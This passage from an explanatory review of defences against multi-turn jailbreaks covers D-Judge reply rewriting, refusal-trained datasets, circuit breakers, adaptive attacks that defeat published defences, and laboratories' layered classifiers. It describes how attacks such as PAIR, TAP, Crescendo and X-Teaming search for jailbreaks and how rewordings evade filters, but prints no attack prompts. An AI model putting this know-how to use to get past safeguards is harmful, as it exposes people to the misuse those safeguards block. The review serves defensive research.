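3. Another model checks whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.
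4. The user, or the attacker's program, receives the rewrite.

Suppose the chatbot that must not write about pineapples gives a harmless explanation of why ripe fruit smells sweet. D-Judge rewrites it as brisk instructions for smelling fruit. If the attacker's judge gives the rewrite full marks, the program stops and reports a jailbreak that didn't happen. If the judge gives it a fairly high score, the attacker model bases its next question on a reply that brought it no closer to a jailbreak.

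Gong and colleagues generated several versions of the same reply and used Llama Guard to score how unsafe each one seemed. They then trained the rewriter to turn a safer-sounding version into a more harmful-sounding one with the same meaning. They used comparisons between versions for training because a defender can't know which judge or scoring scale an attacker will use.

D-Judge lowered the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. On AdvBench objectives, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%. The protection depended on which model the attacker used as a judge. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

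Because D-Judge distorts judges' verdicts, Gong and colleagues measured success on the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended. An attack that stopped early because of a false success therefore counts as a failure, although a person might notice the mistake and carry on. Without the benefit of these early stops, D-Judge still lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 30.8%. The rate was 17.0% when they counted as failures.

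D-Judge protects only against the search for a jailbreak. If the target model writes the forbidden text, the user receives it with its meaning intact. D-Judge should also be much less useful against people who judge the replies themselves. Gong and colleagues don't expect it to work against prompts that an attacker prepared on another model.

The protection would make replies to ordinary users somewhat worse. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, with the largest losses in writing and the humanities. Part of the drop may be measurement error, because MT-Bench uses a language model to score replies. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions, the strictest score stayed at 77%. Rewriting would also add about four seconds to a 500-token reply, at the reported speed and an average of 1.5 attempts per reply.

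The change in tone is a more serious drawback. In one of the researchers' examples, a cautious description of how people break copyright law became a direct instruction to break it. The check on meaning also makes mistakes. People reviewed 100 rewrites and found that about one in ten of those the check accepted had changed how much usable information the reply gave.

Gong and colleagues also trained a version that makes replies sound less harmful. It lowered X-Teaming's success rate to 34.8%, so it protects less, but it seems a much better choice for a public product.

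### The model: training on multi-turn conversations

A developer can also train the target on recorded attacks that end in a refusal. SafeMTData, as *X-Boundary* (2025) describes it, pairs prompts from ActorAttack with refusals and excludes material that overlaps with HarmBench. XGuard-Train is about twenty times larger. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (*X-Teaming*, 2025) made it by generating 30,000 attack conversations from 10,000 harmful requests and replacing the harmful replies with refusals. *TRACE* (2026) describes another set, from the Red Queen attack, with 11,200 pairs of replies that teach a model to prefer the safe reply in each pair.

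Generating successful conversations takes a lot of resources, so it matters whether training on one attack protects against others. Rahman and colleagues report mixed results for Llama 3 8B. After the model was trained on SafeMTData, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%.

They then compared both datasets on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, using 14,000 of XGuard-Train's conversations.

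| Safety data added | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| SafeMTData | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| XGuard-Train | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Each dataset protected best against the attack that produced it. XGuard-Train also gave useful protection against ActorAttack, so training on data from one attack can help defend against another.

In the table's X-Teaming column, the attack had its full budget against the two safety-trained models but apparently a smaller one against the model without safety data, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. Elsewhere, Rahman and colleagues report lower success rates than the table does, 49.1% for SafeMTData and 22.6% for XGuard-Train, and base their headline improvement of 28.3% on them. If the difference comes from the budget, the larger budget more than doubled X-Teaming's success rate against the XGuard-Train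 model.

Safety training can also damage other abilities. Training on SafeMTData cut Qwen2.5 7B's score on school mathematics problems from 70% to 33%, and training on XGuard-Train cut it to 63%. Llama 3.1's score hardly changed with either dataset.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that circuit breakers, an internal safeguard, lowered Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 64.2% to 54.2%. The safeguard's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks that its training hadn't covered. Much of the drop in Crescendo's success came from one of the ten objectives, where the rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

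Gong and colleagues got a much better result with the same defence, circuit breakers, on the same model. Crescendo's success rate fell from 61.0% to 18.9%. They used HarmBench objectives and their own version of the attack. The earlier study used only ten objectives, with 20 runs each, and its automated judges' verdicts didn't always match its definition of success. Circuit breakers probably help against Crescendo, but how much depends heavily on the test. Combining them with D-Judge lowered the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks to 3.0%, compared with 17.0% for circuit breakers alone and 10.7% for D-Judge alone.

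### Stored prompts and adaptive attackers

Many tests of a defence use a stored list of prompts that worked on some other model. The list takes few resources to run and every model receives the same test, but nobody wrote the prompts with this defence in mind. Developers may also have trained the defence on similar prompts. When a stored prompt fails, the test moves on to the next objective, while a real attacker would try again.

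If the pineapple chatbot's developer adds a filter that blocks the words "spiky fruit", and every stored prompt contains those words, the measured success rate drops to zero, even though a tester who read one refusal could describe the fruit another way. A much better filter, one that stops 95% of all possible rewordings, can also look stronger than it is. Testing it with one prompt per objective gives a success rate of about 5%, but an attacker who could try 20 independent rewordings would succeed 64% of the time.

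*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. In a competition with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

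These results are strong evidence that low scores on stored prompts can't show that a defence is robust. They are weaker evidence about what an ordinary attacker would achieve, because Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and sometimes gave the attack information that an outsider wouldn't have. Another limitation is that most of the 12 defences address prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

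*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Defences that did well on stored attacks let adaptive attacks succeed up to 50.0% of the time. Testing every case would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected for their vulnerability. The success rate for the whole benchmark would therefore probably be lower.

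An attack can respond to the target's replies without being tailored to its defence. TAP rewrites its prompts after every reply, but Nasr and colleagues consider it a weak test when run with standard settings and a small budget, because nobody has adjusted it to the defence. Running PAIR, TAP or Crescendo against a protected model is a better test than using a stored list of prompts, but not the strongest one available.

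A test using a stored list of prompts would instead underestimate D-Judge. The stored prompts can't change in response to misleading feedback, so the test would show almost no benefit.

### What laboratories say they deploy

Laboratories now describe several layers of defence, though they seldom publish separate results for gradual attacks.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange. If it detects something suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the user's messages together with the model's replies. An earlier version classified inputs and outputs separately, and classifying them together more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026),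 the accompanying paper, reports that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do, which is a good reason to combine them.

In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That is far below the false alarm rates of most of the research monitors, but it is measured per query instead of per conversation, and the system covers a narrower range of harms. Anthropic estimates that the system increases compute by about 1%. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a strategy that works across many requests).

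OpenAI said in September 2026 that it combines model refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to detect misuse. For its Astra model, it made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations, which a provider would need to notice a search like PAIR's. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through at that refusal rate, so detecting repeated attempts also matters.

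Laboratories also test models against multi-turn attacks before release. In June 2026, Anthropic updated its multi-turn evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with changes in attackers' behaviour. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.
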